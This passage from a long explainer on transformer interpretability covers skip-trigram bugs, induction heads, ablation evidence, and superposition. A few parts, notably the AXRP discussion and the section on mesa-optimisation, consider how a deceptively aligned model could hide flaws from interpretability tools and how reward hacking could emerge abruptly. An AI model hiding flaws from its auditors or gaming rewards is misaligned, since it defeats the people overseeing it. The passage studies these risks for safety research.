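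The tables also contain mistakes. Suppose one head handles two common phrases, "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit must make both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit must make "keep" raise the scores of both "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit receives only what the head copied from "keep", not whether the present token is "in" or "at", so the head also raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The model has to represent a function of three tokens as *f*₁(*a*, *b*) *f*₂(*a*, *c*), with no factor that links the second token to the third. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, gives the example of a head that handles "one … two three" and "one … four five", and therefore also promotes "one … four three". The model can avoid the error by using a different head for each phrase.

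Elhage and colleagues often found such bugs, and presented them as an early case of using interpretability to understand a model's failures. The bugs are trivial, and the team did not measure how much they hurt the model's performance. These bugs are still the paper's best support for its safety motive, because a researcher could predict an odd mistake from the weights before seeing the model make it, and explain why it happened.

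A one-layer model is more than a set of skip-trigrams, because its attention weights add up to one. A token that attracts more attention therefore takes it away from the others. Suppose every text consists of "red" or "blue", then "cat" or "dog", then a colon, and the right continuation is "yes" for a red cat or a blue dog and "no" otherwise. If each earlier word added its own fixed amount to the score for "yes" over "no", the amounts for "red" and "cat" would have to sum to a positive number, as would those for "blue" and "dog". The amounts for "red" and "dog" would have to sum to a negative number, as would those for "blue" and "cat". No such amounts exist, because the two positive sums contain the same four numbers as the two negative sums and so must have the same total.

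Two attention heads can solve the problem. The first normally attends to the animal and writes "yes" for a cat and "no" for a dog, but if "blue" is present, it attends to that instead and writes nothing. The second gives the opposite answers, and attends to "red" and writes nothing if that word is present. The entry for "cat" in the first head's tables doesn't show that the head writes nothing when "blue" is present. The paper mentions in a footnote that the attention pattern depends on all the earlier tokens, but its language about reading skip-trigrams off the weights makes this easy to miss.

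### How the team tested for copying

In many of the largest entries, a token raised its own score. For instance, a name that had already appeared in a text became more likely to appear again where it would fit. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to measure how common this copying was. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales it. For an expanded OV table, an eigenvector is a weighted combination of tokens. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to a combination raises the scores of that same combination, as when plural words make other plural words more likely. In a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues are equally common. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were copying to a significant degree.

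Inspection of the tables agreed with that count, and so did their diagonals, which hold each token's effect on its own score and were mostly positive. The researchers warned, however, that positive eigenvalues do not prove that a head copies every token. A small example shows why:

| | Attend to A | Attend to B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | −1 | −2 |
| Score of B | 5 | 6 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix, 1 and 4, are both positive, yet attending to A lowers A's score. The test detects copying on average, which was enough to describe what most heads do, but an auditor who needed every token to behave a certain way would have to check the individual entries.

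### Two and a half billion entries

Path expansion makes a head's weights meaningful by turning them into much larger tables. A head's four matrices contain fewer than 200,000 numbers. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, its expanded OV table has 50,000 × 50,000 = 2.5 billion entries. Its QK table is the same size, so the 12 heads of a one-layer model expand to about 60 billion entries in total.

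Elhage and colleagues asked whether this counts as fully understanding the model. They said they understood it the way one understands a large database or a giant linear regression. No "algorithmic mystery" remained, in their view, but the model contained far too much for anyone to hold in their head. They compared it to a compressed version of the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules. They said that expanding the model had left them with "a giant pile of cards".

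The tables suit an argument that depends on listing everything, because a computer can read them and they support some claims about every possible input. A head's attention weights are positive and add up to one, so what the head adds to the score of a given token can never exceed the largest entry in that token's row of the OV table. Leaving normalization aside, checking 50,000 entries gives a limit that holds for every text. Elhage and colleagues did not use their tables in this way, and the result is modest, since it concerns the score of a single token and not a property like dishonesty. But it shows that a complete description can establish a limit for all inputs, which tests cannot do. A complete description was possible here because it listed tokens, which come with the model, whereas features have to be discovered.

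On AXRP, Daniel Filan raised the concern that the expanded tables obscure the fact that all their information passes through a narrow bottleneck, which limits what they can contain. Nanda guessed that the losses at the bottleneck were mostly noise, but called this "dangerous reasoning" if a system were trying to defeat the researchers' tools. Such a system might hide flaws in what the compression leaves out, and the approach would miss them. Nanda did not expect this to matter for the networks of the time, though it would for a deceptively aligned model.

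### A correction to the two-layer results

The second layer of a two-layer model can use the first layer's output. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reported that this happened in only one significant way in the model it analysed, with a single first-layer head influencing where certain second-layer heads attended. Those second-layer heads were the induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

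The statement that nothing else significant was going on turned out to be wrong. The team had measured how strongly each pair of heads interacts by multiplying their matrices and taking the Frobenius norm of the product, a measure of its overall size. To save computation, a library they had written changed the order of multiplication, which preserves eigenvalues but can change the norm. The reordered calculation responded strongly to induction heads and filtered out other interactions. In a comment added to the paper, Olah published a corrected diagram in which two of the induction heads also draw on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

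The error affected only one diagram, and the main finding about induction heads still held. In February 2023 Nanda had also told AXRP that the original statement was "probably just wrong", citing experiments by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on a different two-layer model. The researchers were right about the interaction they found but wrong that there were no others. Enumerative safety depends on claims that nothing has been missed, and a bug in one library was enough to produce a false claim of this kind about a model with 24 heads.

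### The obstacle of the MLP layers

The paper's method has little success with the MLP layers in full-sized language models, which Elhage and colleagues called a major weakness. In a standard transformer with a residual stream of *d* dimensions, each layer has about 4*d*² attention parameters. Each MLP layer has 4*d* neurons with *d* incoming and *d* outgoing weights apiece, for a total of 8*d*² parameters. MLP layers therefore hold two thirds of these parameters. Researchers can understand less than the remaining third without understanding the MLP layers, because many attention heads read from them or write to them.

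Path expansion fails at the neurons because their activation function is not linear, and the framework offered no equivalent of freezing the attention patterns. The method still works on either side of the neurons. Multiplying matrices shows which tokens excite a neuron, directly or through an attention head. For the last MLP layer, another product gives the neuron's effect on every next token's score. If researchers knew what each neuron represented, they could combine these results and reason through the layer much as the Circuits project had done with vision models.

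Elhage and colleagues found it much harder to form hypotheses about MLP neurons than about attention heads, despite good reasons to expect the neurons to be readable. An MLP layer has a privileged basis, which should encourage features to line up with neurons, and it is much wider than the residual stream. The exception to this difficulty was a group of neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. They concluded that the clearest way forward would require individually interpretable neurons, "which we've had limited success finding".

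A later result shows that the difficulty with MLP layers lies more in what their neurons mean than in the form of their equations. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (2023) proves that an MLP layer can be rewritten as a sum of attention heads with an internal dimension of 1, one for each neuron, given an extra token and an unusual rule about which tokens each head may attend to. An ordinary transformer can therefore be converted into an attention-only one, to which the framework's techniques apply in principle. With a residual stream of 768 dimensions, however, each MLP layer would typically become 3,072 heads, and working out when one of those heads is active is no easier than doing so for the original neuron.

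### Superposition in the residual stream

The 2021 paper already uses the word "superposition" in a passage about the residual stream. At layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, 25 MLP layers have written to the stream, each with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. These earlier neurons outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and they have to communicate through it with about as many later neurons. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the neurons were "somehow communicating in superposition".

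The researchers called the residual stream a bottleneck activation, meaning a smaller space through which information passes between two larger ones, and expected such spaces to be unusually hard to interpret. This was a major reason for using virtual weights, which connect one layer to another without anyone having to interpret the stream between them. At this stage the researchers could partly work around superposition. In a summary of later research added to the paper in February 2023, Olah called the lack of progress on MLP layers the paper's biggest weakness and said the team had suspected that superposition was the cause.

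## Induction heads and in-context learning

In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads, which Anthropic's researchers had earlier found in a two-layer model, might account for most in-context learning in language models of every size. In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text to improve its predictions, with no change to its weights. The evidence was strong for small models without MLP layers but mostly correlational for large models. Later experiments have supported a narrower claim.

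### How two heads continue a pattern

Suppose a text reads "Priya thanked Tom, and then Priya", and treat each word as one token. A model that continues the pattern will raise the score of "thanked". A single layer of attention cannot generally do this, because a head's attention score depends only on the present token and the token it might attend to, and the vector for "thanked" contains no information about the "Priya" before it.

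Two heads in different layers can solve the problem together. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The stream at "thanked" then contains information about the word and its predecessor, "Priya". In the second layer, the induction head computes its query from the current token, "Priya", and its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The query matches the key at "thanked", so the induction head attends there, and its OV circuit raises the score of "thanked".

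The researchers call this K-composition because the later head computes its keys from an earlier head's output. In Q-composition, the later head's query depends on an earlier head. In V-composition, the information it copies depends on an earlier head, and this produces the virtual attention heads described in the 2021 framework. Every induction head in the small models they had studied by 2022 had a QK circuit that used a previous-token head to match tokens to themselves, and an OV circuit that copied tokens.

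Unlike a skip-trigram, this rule does not depend on which tokens are involved. The heads do not need a stored entry linking "Priya" to "thanked", so they can continue a sequence that never occurred in training.

Other weights can produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of a different mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then uses Q-composition to attend to the position after it. Seeing a head continue patterns is therefore not enough to identify the circuit responsible.

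### A test on random tokens

Olsson and colleagues could identify induction heads from the weights of small attention-only models, but not from those of models with MLP layers. They therefore defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token ("prefix matching") and raise that token's score ("copying").

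To score prefix matching, Anthropic's researchers drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common, and repeated the sequence four times. The score is the average share of attention a head gives to the tokens it would attend to if it were performing induction. They used random tokens because a head could score well on ordinary text by using general statistics about which words go together. To score copying, they measured how much a head boosted the token it attended to relative to other tokens, on a scale from −1 to 1. In small attention-only models, both scores correlated well with measures computed from the weights. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the same criterion to public models and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onward.

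Olsson and colleagues compared their approach to that of a neuroscientist who studies how a brain develops and how it responds to injury and disturbance. They attributed the difficulty of reading larger models to the number of layers and the presence of MLPs. Their paper does not mention superposition. It matters to the history of enumerative safety because they relied on indirect evidence instead of full reverse engineering as soon as the models had MLP layers. Such evidence can show that a mechanism is probably at work, but it is poorly suited to ruling out other mechanisms.

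### An abrupt change early in training

The study covered 34 transformers, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots of each model during training and measured how much context improved its predictions. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Their in-context learning score is the difference between the average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text.

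In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 jumped early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. It rose from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training curve had a visible bump. Olsson and colleagues called this transition a phase change. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

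"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also examines individual predictions in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. During the phase change, a model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Induction heads should cause this mistake, so it is better evidence of their role than the improvement alone.

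The timing is still only correlational evidence. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that models might be learning at that point to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible. They had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, compared with 200 of each small one, so it is less surprising that several changes seemed to coincide.

After the phase change, the in-context learning score was about the same for a two-layer model as for the model with 13 billion parameters. The large model predicted better at every position, but gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. Olsson and colleagues found the similarity in scores strange and checked that it held for other choices of token position. They should also have taken it as a warning that the score probably misses much of what people value in the larger model's use of context.

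### Changing the architecture and removing heads

To go beyond correlation, the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads. In their "smeared key" models, each head's key at position *j* is a blend of the usual keys for that token and the one before:

*k*′ⱼ = σ(α) *k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) *k*ⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own α during training, and σ converts it to a fraction between 0 and 1. The blend gives a head the information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply. If induction heads drive the phase change, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through it, and they did. Two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than usual.

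This is good evidence that access to the preceding token was what one-layer models lacked, but weaker evidence about induction heads specifically, since smeared keys would help any mechanism that depends on what came before the attended token. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads were the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and accepted that larger models might also use other mechanisms.

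The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" came from more than 50,000 ablations. Each set one attention head's output to zero while keeping the attention patterns frozen, as in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021). Removing a previous-token head this way does not stop an induction head from finding its match, so the method attributes to the induction head alone an effect that depends on both heads.

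In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues thought this was because a model can predict some tokens from either general statistics or the context, so it gains more from the context when its knowledge of general statistics is damaged.

Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, because removing a head can disrupt some neurons by shifting their inputs, even if the head had no real role in the behaviour. The researchers had no ablations for their full-scale models, where the compute needed to test every head grows faster than the size of the model.

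Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replicated the small-model result and described it in a comment published with the paper. Redwood's team trained two-layer attention-only transformers and replaced the attention scores of particular heads with idealised ones. They then compared the resulting loss with the loss from removing the head altogether:

- An idealised previous-token head, which attended only to the token before, recovered 99% of the difference.
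- An idealised induction head, which attended to the first token and to exact matches, recovered about 65%.
- Letting the induction head also match on the last two tokens, so that "A B C … A B" leads to C, recovered a further 10%.

The simple description of the previous-token head is almost complete. The description of the induction head leaves about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained, even in a two-layer model with no neurons. That is a respectable result for explaining how a model works, but an auditor trying to rule something out would need to know what the remaining quarter does.

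Ablations can also understate what a head does. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only models to label images from two examples. Accuracy stayed at about 98% when they removed the strongest induction head, and also when they kept that head and removed all the other second-layer heads. Removing any one of the weaker heads made almost no difference, though together they could do nearly the whole task. A researcher who removed heads one at a time might wrongly conclude that most of them played no part.

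### The extrapolation to large models

For large models, Olsson and colleagues relied on the coincidence in timing and three further arguments. They found heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that passed the random-token test and also matched more abstract patterns. One attended to the corresponding words in an English sentence while the model processed French and German versions. Another matched lines such as "July bird: 0" and "gray strawberry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type.

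Olsson and colleagues suggested that these heads follow the same rule with looser matching. If something similar to A was followed by something similar to B earlier in the text, the heads predict B when A appears. The examples make this plausible, but the researchers chose which few heads to show. The translation head also scored only 0.20 for copying, compared with 0.89 for a head that repeats text literally. The researchers guessed that later layers process the translation head's output further.

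A more theoretical argument was that the known mechanism of induction heads should help in any model. An induction head treats the earlier text as a set of examples and finds the nearest match, a method that improves with more examples. This is a good reason to think induction heads contribute something, but it does not establish how much. The last argument, continuity, was that large and small models went through similar phase changes, with similar scores before and after, so the simplest guess was that the mechanism was the same. The researchers' main worry was that larger models have enough heads to form other kinds of composition at the same time, and that these together could matter more than induction.

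They graded their best evidence for each claim as follows:

| Claim | Small, attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The paper's main hypothesis is about the bottom-right cell. Olsson and colleagues called their evidence for it preliminary and indirect, and said they were publishing it partly to establish a norm of reporting such inconclusive evidence.

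### Which heads drive few-shot learning

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model completes a task after seeing several worked examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues chose the loss difference because it was more general, though they noted that it did not isolate particular behaviours. They expected the loss difference and few-shot learning to correlate on average.

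Few-shot learning often requires more than copying. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:", a model should answer "Nairobi", which is not in the prompt. Researchers have since found function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a representation of the task, in this case naming a capital. To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer reveals the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measure how much the probability of the correct answer recovers.

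Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Few heads ranked in the top 2% on both measures, but heads that scored high on one tended to score fairly high on the other. Earlier ablations of induction heads had therefore removed some function-vector heads too. When they kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially when the top induction heads were kept.

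The ranking was reversed on the 2022 loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Olsson and colleagues' finding holds for the quantity they measured, but it does not explain few-shot learning in larger models.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. They speculated that induction might help models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism, in which case the phase change could still matter indirectly to few-shot learning.

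Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training a one-billion-parameter model without rewarding it for copying. They excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier matching pair, which was 31.7% of the training data. This model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary one at repeating random sequences, and the abrupt change in the loss difference disappeared. Yet on 34 tasks that call for more than copying, it averaged 19.5%, close to the ordinary model's 20.6%. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, the model trained without copying scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%.

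Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the loss difference using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On these texts, even the ordinary model showed no sudden jump. The phase change reported in 2022 therefore seems to mark the point at which models learn to copy, and other kinds of in-context learning can develop without it. But the model still formed some weaker induction heads, so the experiment does not show that few-shot learning is possible without any. *Beyond Induction Heads* reports that a model's ability to infer a task from examples develops in several phases, each with a different circuit.

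Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, made the opposite change, adding short copying exercises to the training data of models with up to a billion parameters. The exercises increased induction-head activity but did not reliably improve few-shot learning. But removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt performance more than removing random heads. Some of that harm may come from heads that also carry function vectors, the overlap Yin and Steinhardt identified, but the result is still a reason not to dismiss induction heads altogether. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) also reports that performance dropped substantially when researchers removed the top prefix-matching heads from a model that handles both speech and text.

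How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how developers build it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary three-billion-parameter model with one grown by duplicating layers during training and one that runs a block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads hurt the loss difference more. But the two models that reuse layers relied more on induction heads for both than the ordinary model did. Researchers who know exactly what an induction head does therefore cannot assume that it matters equally in the next model they audit.

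*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) describes tests on eight small open models. Removing the top induction head impaired copying, but removing the MLP layer at the same depth impaired it as much or more. This suggests that an account of copying based on induction heads alone is incomplete. It does not show that neurons do most of the copying, because an entire MLP layer is a much larger part of a model than one head.

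### Abrupt changes, long prompts and mesa-optimisation

Olsson and colleagues gave three safety reasons for studying in-context learning and the phase change. One was that dangerous abilities might appear abruptly, leaving people little time to prepare. They cited reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, as a problem that can emerge this way. As far as they knew, no one had previously given a mechanistic account of a phase change in machine learning.

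Singh and colleagues later explained in more detail why such a change can be abrupt. They fixed parts of the induction mechanism in their finished form from the start of training and watched the rest develop. Three parts had to form: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the answer. When two were in place, the third developed smoothly, but when all three had to develop together, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly.

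A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model must learn three numbers whose product should be 1. Training changes each number at a rate proportional to the remaining error multiplied by the other two numbers. When all three are 0.1, this is 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.01. When all three are 0.5, it is 0.875 × 0.25, or about 0.22, so learning is about 20 times faster. Researchers who knew the parts of a dangerous ability might therefore be able to track them before the ability appeared. But Singh and colleagues already knew which parts to look for and worked with a small model on an artificial task.

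In-context learning is also a concern because it lets a model's behaviour change during use, when developers might otherwise treat that behaviour as more or less fixed after training. Olsson and colleagues noted that a model's behaviour is harder to anticipate after a long context, and that even a behaviour learned in training could resurface where nobody wants it. A safety claim therefore has to cover far more situations.

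The third concern was mesa-optimisation, the possibility that a trained model runs an optimisation process with its own objective. In-context learning would be an obvious route to this, since the model adapts without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues wrote that induction heads seemed to be the primary mechanism of in-context learning, at least in small models, and that they "did not observe any evidence of mesa-optimizers". An induction head matches and copies rather than searching for a plan that serves a goal.

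This is reassuring about induction heads, but it is weak evidence that the models contained no mesa-optimisers. None of the experiments tested for one, and Hubinger and colleagues had already noted that there was no formal specification of optimisation to test against. The causal evidence came from small models, where a sophisticated internal planner would be least likely. In the large models, the researchers could neither reverse engineer the abstract heads nor run ablations.

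The measurements were also averages over many texts. Olsson and colleagues noted that even the emergence of arithmetic would be microscopic on a loss curve. A mesa-optimiser that became active only in rare situations could be just as hard to see, and could coexist with induction heads that handled most ordinary in-context learning. Kapl and colleagues cite later studies in which transformers learned computations resembling gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, in restricted regression tasks. Fitting a curve to examples in a prompt is a form of optimisation that a transformer can carry out with fixed weights, though it does not imply a hidden goal. A test on repeated random tokens would not detect this kind of optimisation.

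## Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

Anthropic's researchers could interpret attention heads in small models from their weights, but they made little progress with MLP neurons, many of which are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one. The vision model InceptionV1 has clear cases of both. Its curve detectors are monosemantic, while another of its neurons responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elhage and colleagues wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that in large language models it "actually seems rare" for neurons to correspond to clean features. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

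Researchers noticed polysemanticity long before Anthropic existed. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a history of the idea, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. In 2020, Geva and colleagues found that neurons in a small language model each responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

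Polysemanticity is hard to measure because someone has to decide which patterns are unrelated. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that were most active for each of the two classes in IMDB, a set of film reviews, and found an overlap of more than 60%. But a neuron that detects film reviews would be in both groups. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs may also share a word, so a neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks may just detect the word "bank".

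### More features than neurons

According to the superposition hypothesis, polysemantic neurons arise because networks represent more features than they have neurons. A layer with *n* neurons can have at most *n* directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more than *n* features, some of their directions must overlap, and the features cannot each have their own neuron. Elhage and colleagues describe such a network as a noisy simulation of a larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

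This is possible because the number of directions that can be *nearly* perpendicular to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.01, positive or negative. With ten billion random directions, the chance that every pair is within six degrees of a right angle is at least 98%.

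The small overlaps still cause interference, because a reading along one feature's direction picks up a little of every other active feature. The combined error grows with the square root of the number of active features. If each has a strength of 1, then 100 active features in 10,000 dimensions produce noise of about 0.1, which is small enough to ignore. With 10,000 active features, the noise is about 1, as large as the signal. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is rarely active. This is plausible for language, since most passages are not in Korean and few mention a given person.

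*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which a single number stores two on-or-off features. One feature sets the number to 1 and the other sets it to −1. Reading positive values as one feature and negative values as the other fails only when both are active and cancel out. If each is independently active on 1% of inputs, that happens on one input in 10,000, whereas storing only one feature would mean missing the other on one input in 100. This method requires a nonlinear step because it treats positive and negative values differently. The best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

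### Four ideas that are easy to confuse

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one possible reason for it. Researchers also speak of distributed representations, usually meaning that a feature involves several neurons, and of layers without a privileged basis. A layer with two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, is enough to show most of the differences:

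| Arrangement | Feature directions | What the neurons respond to | Superposition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | French (1, 0); music (0, 1) | One feature each | No |
| Rotated | French (0.71, 0.71); music (−0.71, 0.71) | Both neurons respond to both features | No |
| Crowded | French (1, 0); music (−0.5, 0.87); code (−0.5, −0.87) | One neuron responds to all three features, the other to two | Yes |

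Shi and colleagues use a 45-degree rotation to show that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. The rotated features are still at right angles, and rotating them back loses nothing. Unlike a layer in superposition, the rotated layer has no more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues give a formal test for superposition. If the columns of a matrix *W* are the feature directions, the layer exhibits superposition when *W*ᵀ*W* is not invertible, which is always true when there are more features than dimensions.

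The rotated layer is a distributed representation because each feature involves both neurons, but it has no superposition. A distributed representation does not require polysemantic neurons either. In a layer of four neurons, two could represent French and the other two music.

The term "distributed" also has a broader meaning, which Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, divided into composition and superposition. Composition describes a thing by several independent properties. For example, a word embedding, which assigns each word a vector, might have directions for singular or plural, male or female, and large or small. Together, these can distinguish eight kinds of word. Composition and superposition compete for the same space because composition requires several features to be active together, which is when overlapping features interfere.

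In a layer without a privileged basis, such as the residual stream, the aligned and rotated arrangements are interchangeable, so it makes no sense to ask which neurons are polysemantic. Anthropic's researchers generally use the word "neuron" only for layers with a privileged basis. Superposition can occur in either kind of layer.

The distinction is less clear in practice than the 2021 framework suggested. The Transformer Circuits Thread reported in March 2023 that individual coordinates of the residual stream are special in trained transformers. The team tentatively attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each coordinate separately.

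### What counts as a feature

A claim that a network has more features than dimensions depends on what counts as a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three definitions:

- **Any function of the input.** This is precise but far too generous. "Cat plus car" is a function of the input just as much as "cat" is, so a neuron that responds to both would be monosemantic by definition. Elhage and colleagues wanted a definition that picks out the basic parts and excludes arbitrary mixtures of them.
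- **A property that people can understand.** This fits the examples that motivated the research, but it excludes anything people do not yet understand. If AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, relied on a chemical structure unknown to science, that structure would not count as a feature.
- **A property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.** Curve detectors qualify because they appear in one capable vision model after another. Elhage and colleagues wrote the paper with this definition in mind, while conceding that it is slightly circular.

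The choice of definition matters to anyone who wants to list every feature. Counting any function as a feature makes the list infinite, while a complete list of only the understandable properties could omit the one an auditor most needs to see. The definition based on larger networks avoids both problems but leaves the required size unspecified. Anthropic's team had already seen a neuron for hexadecimal text in a small model apparently split into neurons for particular hexadecimal characters in a larger one. If such splitting continues as models grow, the list has no obvious end.

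### From word senses to neurons

The hypothesis has roots in research on words with several meanings. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied embeddings that give each word a single vector, whatever it means in a given sentence. "Tie", for example, can be a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. They argued that its vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if they were separate words:

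*v*(tie) ≈ α₁ *v*(clothing) + α₂ *v*(match) + α₃ *v*(act)

In their theory, the weights are the frequencies of the senses. They tested this by merging random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words and training new vectors for them. With GloVe, a standard embedding method, the new vectors had an average cosine similarity to the predicted ones of 0.91 for 1,000 pairs and 0.77 for 30,000 pairs.

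Knowing that a vector is a sum does not reveal its parts, because infinitely many sets of vectors have the same total. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for about 2,000 directions that would let them build each word's vector from only a few. This method, called sparse coding, can find a direction for clothing because that direction is part of the vectors for "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie". Sparse autoencoders later applied the same principle to the activations of language models. Word senses are a somewhat different case, though, because the senses of "tie" are mixed when every use of the word shares one vector, whereas Anthropic's hypothesis concerns separate features that share the dimensions of a layer.

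In 2020, Olah and colleagues extended the idea to neurons in *Zoom In*. They traced a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects cars and found that the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so it may have mixed them to save neurons rather than because it could not tell them apart. The mixing would do little harm if cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place. The example is suggestive, but it is a single circuit, and as late as June 2022 Anthropic's team acknowledged that there was little evidence for the hypothesis.

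### An activation function for readable neurons

That month, the team published an informal note on why the problem mattered and a paper on a possible solution. In the note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah extended the comparison between a network and a compiled program, likening parameters to the program's instructions and activations to its memory. A weight is meaningless to someone who doesn't understand the activations it connects, just as an instruction such as *y* = *x* + 5 is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what *x* and *y* represent.

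Programmers make sense of a large memory by dividing it into variables they can understand separately. A hundred binary variables have about 10³⁰ possible combinations, but a reader needs to learn only a hundred meanings. Olah argued that interpretability needs a similar division of activations into features, and that finding it is arguably the central task. Polysemantic neurons make this division hard to find because each one responds to several unrelated features.

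Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make the features line up with neurons by changing the activation function. The usual function, GeLU, acts on each neuron separately. Its replacement, SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(*x*) = *x* ⊙ softmax(*x*)

SoLU multiplies each value in a layer by its softmax weight. The weights sum to 1, and the largest values get most of that total. A feature concentrated in one neuron barely changes, so (4, 0, 0, 0) stays at about (4, 0, 0, 0). A feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks, so (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Training should therefore favour giving each feature its own neuron.

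Used alone, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The researchers fixed this by adding LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's output to a standard size. With it, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size.

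To measure interpretability, three of the researchers looked at 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron they spent a minute or two reading roughly 20 passages that activated it strongly. They marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

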